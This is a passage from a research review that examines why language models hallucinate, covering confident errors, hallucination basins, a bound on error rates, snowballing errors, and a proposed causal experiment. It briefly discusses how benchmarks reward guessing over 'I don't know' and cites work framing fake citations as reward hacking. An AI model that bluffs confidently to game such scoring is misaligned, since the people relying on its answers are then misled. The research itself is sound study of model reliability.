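Some false answers hardly vary. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy run and five sampled runs, then put the same questions into different prompts. One prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another described a student called Bob, who only needs to pass a test, and included deliberate spelling mistakes.

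The researchers measured the models' certainty on the resulting errors in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. They chose the certainty threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers, and between 10 and 40 per cent of the hallucinations were above it. With the child's prompt, about a fifth of the hallucinations from the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. A stricter threshold would also reject more correct answers, because many of them had low certainty.

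The errors made with certainty were partly consistent across the two prompts. Of the questions that produced one under either prompt, 7 to 36 per cent did so under both, compared with 2 to 13 per cent for randomly chosen sets of hallucinations of the same size.

These errors are a serious problem for detectors that sample several answers to one prompt, but they don't show that the model is insensitive to its input. Each error appeared when a new prompt replaced one that had produced the right answer. Bob's prompt also describes a weaker student, which could make wrong answers more appropriate. *HACK* (2025) similarly treats knowledge and certainty as separate dimensions of hallucination, and notes earlier findings that different paraphrases can produce both correct and false answers.

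A model that has learned a common misconception could give the same false answer under every wording and with any small amount of noise. No method that relies on variation would detect this error. Simhi and colleagues excluded such cases by selecting only questions the model could answer correctly.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, attribute hallucinations to stability. In their theory, a hidden state can fall into a region where each layer moves it closer to a default state. They estimate this default state by averaging over prompts with little content, such as "Hello". The hidden state loses information about the question, and the model then produces a fluent answer that doesn't depend on the question. Small differences would shrink in such a region, which is the opposite of what Luan and colleagues propose.

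The evidence for these regions varies greatly by task and model. A classifier that used the distance from a class centre separated true from false answers almost perfectly on some question-answering datasets, with a score of 0.98 for Llama-3.2-1B on one of them (0.5 is chance). On summaries, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. The largest Llama model reversed the usual pattern, scoring 0.57 on the same question-answering dataset and 0.94 on a set of common misconceptions, where the theory predicts poor separation. One of the theorems gives a lower bound on the ratio of the spread of true answers to the spread of false ones. This bound rises with the number of valid answers, but the measured ratio was highest on questions with a single valid answer.

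To test for a causal effect, Cherukuri and Varshney moved the hidden states of true answers toward the centre of the false answers' states and reported a higher probability of hallucination. In the method they describe, this probability comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the two groups. Moving a state toward one group's centre would normally raise the classifier's probability for that group, whether or not the model then writes anything false. Better evidence would be false statements in the generated text and a direct measurement showing that nearby states converge.

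### Why a stable model would still hallucinate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve sensitivity. They compare generating text with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. A language model can do this by classifying a statement as valid if it assigns it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

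rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of wrong judgements − V/E − m,

where V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements, and m measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, there are about 364 false dates for every correct one, so V/E is only about 0.003. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 20 per cent of statements about birthdays, at least about 40 per cent of the birthdays it generates will therefore be wrong. The test set for these judgements has to contain equal shares of valid and false statements.

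Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially difficult because a model can't work out one from the others. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays after its initial training, even if the data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and the model should answer only when the answer has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right.

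The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time, so instability is not necessary for hallucination. The proof also explains why hallucinations often vary. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, they got three different wrong dates. A model with no information about a date spreads its probability over many dates, so random sampling picks different ones.

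The theory doesn't rule out other causes. It sets a minimum error rate, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model's architecture can add more errors. It also explains less about the cases Simhi and colleagues studied, in which a model had already answered the question correctly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes, but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer.

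### Do errors build on earlier errors?

When a model generates a false statement, that statement becomes part of the context for the text that follows. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false claims. When the researchers presented those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. So at least some of the later errors came from the earlier answer and not from missing knowledge. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains this without instability. It proposes that a false premise strengthens the model's learned associations with other false content, as a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the association with Elton John.

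The exponential often mentioned in discussions of accumulating errors usually comes from multiplying probabilities, not from chaos. If each token has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 tokens are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. This chance falls exponentially with length even though no error affects any other. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that this calculation is too pessimistic. They cite studies in which only about 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depended on distant context, while the rest became easier to predict as the text grew.

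*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how strongly one false claim affects the next. Chakrabarti split long answers from the Qwen3 models into separate claims and checked them using Claude with web search. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely.

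These figures show that one unsupported claim makes the next more likely, but they do not show exponential growth. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of an unsupported claim was 29 per cent after a supported one, and therefore about 50 per cent after an unsupported one. If each claim depends only on the one before it, an unsupported claim would raise the chance that the next is unsupported by 21 percentage points, the one after that by 4 points and the third by 1 point. The effect would shrink about fivefold each time, and the overall rate of unsupported claims would level off at about 37 per cent, close to the 35 per cent observed in this model's answers.

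Chakrabarti compared each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. The probabilities differed sharply at the first unsupported claim, but the difference halved within three to five tokens.

He also found that the error rate rose over the course of an answer and that the relative rise was generally greater in larger models. He concludes from this that larger models are less reliable. But their relative rise is large partly because they start with few errors. The error rate rose by 14 per cent in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, from 63 to about 72 per cent, and by 153 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 11 to about 28 per cent. The larger model was more accurate at both the start and the end of the answer. Some of the rise could also come from the subject matter, if models state well-known facts first and obscure details later.

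Chakrabarti's main causal experiment used a stronger model to adjust other models' token probabilities during generation. Where the two models' predictions differed enough, he reduced how much the difference varied across the possible next tokens while keeping the average difference the same. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent in six models. The experiment doesn't isolate instability, however, because the adjustment also draws on the stronger model's knowledge. If the weaker model gives a wrong date a probability of 30 per cent and the stronger one gives it 0.1 per cent, the method will usually make that date less likely. A better control would apply the same intervention using a reference model with no more knowledge than the original.

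Errors that follow other errors are also harder to detect. In the four Qwen3 models that Chakrabarti tested, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower for unsupported claims that followed an earlier unsupported claim than for those that came first. Once a false premise is in the text, sampled continuations tend to be consistent with it. Almost four fifths of the unsupported claims in this test followed an earlier one.

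Long calculations show similar dependence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models carried out many simple steps in a row and made more errors when their history already contained some. Performance improved when the researchers showed the model only its most recent steps, but this works only for tasks that don't need the older ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), from the same line of work, reports that larger models had this problem too, but that it disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Feeding a model its own output therefore doesn't inevitably cause this dependence.

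Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, come closest to describing an internal disturbance that builds up. They argue that on repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, small errors in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula, whose two parameters are the noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions. But errors can accumulate by simple addition, without chaos, and a good fit to accuracy doesn't show what happens inside the model.

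To test whether the effect of a false claim grows or later claims simply depend on context, researchers could stop a model partway through an answer, insert either a true or a false claim of similar length and probability, and let it continue. They would then compare the error rates after true and false insertions for the first claim that follows, the second, and each later one. If the difference kept growing by the same factor from one claim to the next, that would suggest exponential growth, at least until the error rate approached its maximum. A constant or shrinking difference would indicate only dependence on context.

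### A causal test

Disturbances can cause hallucinations if they are large enough. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) describes adding noise to recordings to make speech-recognition systems hallucinate, and cites earlier work in which an extra token at the start of a sentence caused hallucinations in text. This doesn't show that hallucinations in normal use come from the growth of small disturbances. To test that, researchers would have to change how much a model amplifies disturbances while keeping its knowledge and confidence the same.

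They can't keep everything else the same, because a model's errors depend only on the token probabilities it produces. Two models with identical probabilities for every possible text would make the same errors equally often, however different their Jacobians were. High sensitivity can cause an error only if there is a disturbance to amplify. The test therefore has to match the models on undisturbed questions and compare them on disturbed ones:

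1. Make several copies of one model and fine-tune them on the same text. In some copies, penalize the growth of small random changes between the first and last layers. In others, reward it. Leave the rest as controls.
2. In every copy, also penalize any change in the answer probabilities for a large set of short factual questions.
3. On new questions, check that the copies still give the same answers with the same probabilities. Measure the growth of small changes through the whole stack to confirm that the copies differ in sensitivity.
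4. Ask about the same facts with several kinds of disturbance, such as noise in the hidden states, low-precision arithmetic, careful rewording or unrelated text before the question. Count the false answers.

If sensitivity causes hallucination, the more sensitive copies of the model should make more errors when disturbed, and the difference should disappear when the disturbance is removed. If missing knowledge causes both sensitivity and hallucination, all the copies should make about the same number of errors. Hallucination detectors that rely on noise might then work less well on the less sensitive copies, even though those copies hallucinate about as often.

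The experiment would need about 6,000 questions per copy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20 and 18 per cent. Comparing the copies question by question would reduce that number. The penalty on growth could make it harder for the model to distinguish similar questions, so the check in step 3 would have to include pairs of questions that differ by one important word.

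Jones's steering experiment has part of this design. Jones switched the soft-token map in and out of chaos, which made no clear difference to accuracy. But the experiment tested multiplication rather than factual questions, and the chaotic loop was not used to produce the answers.
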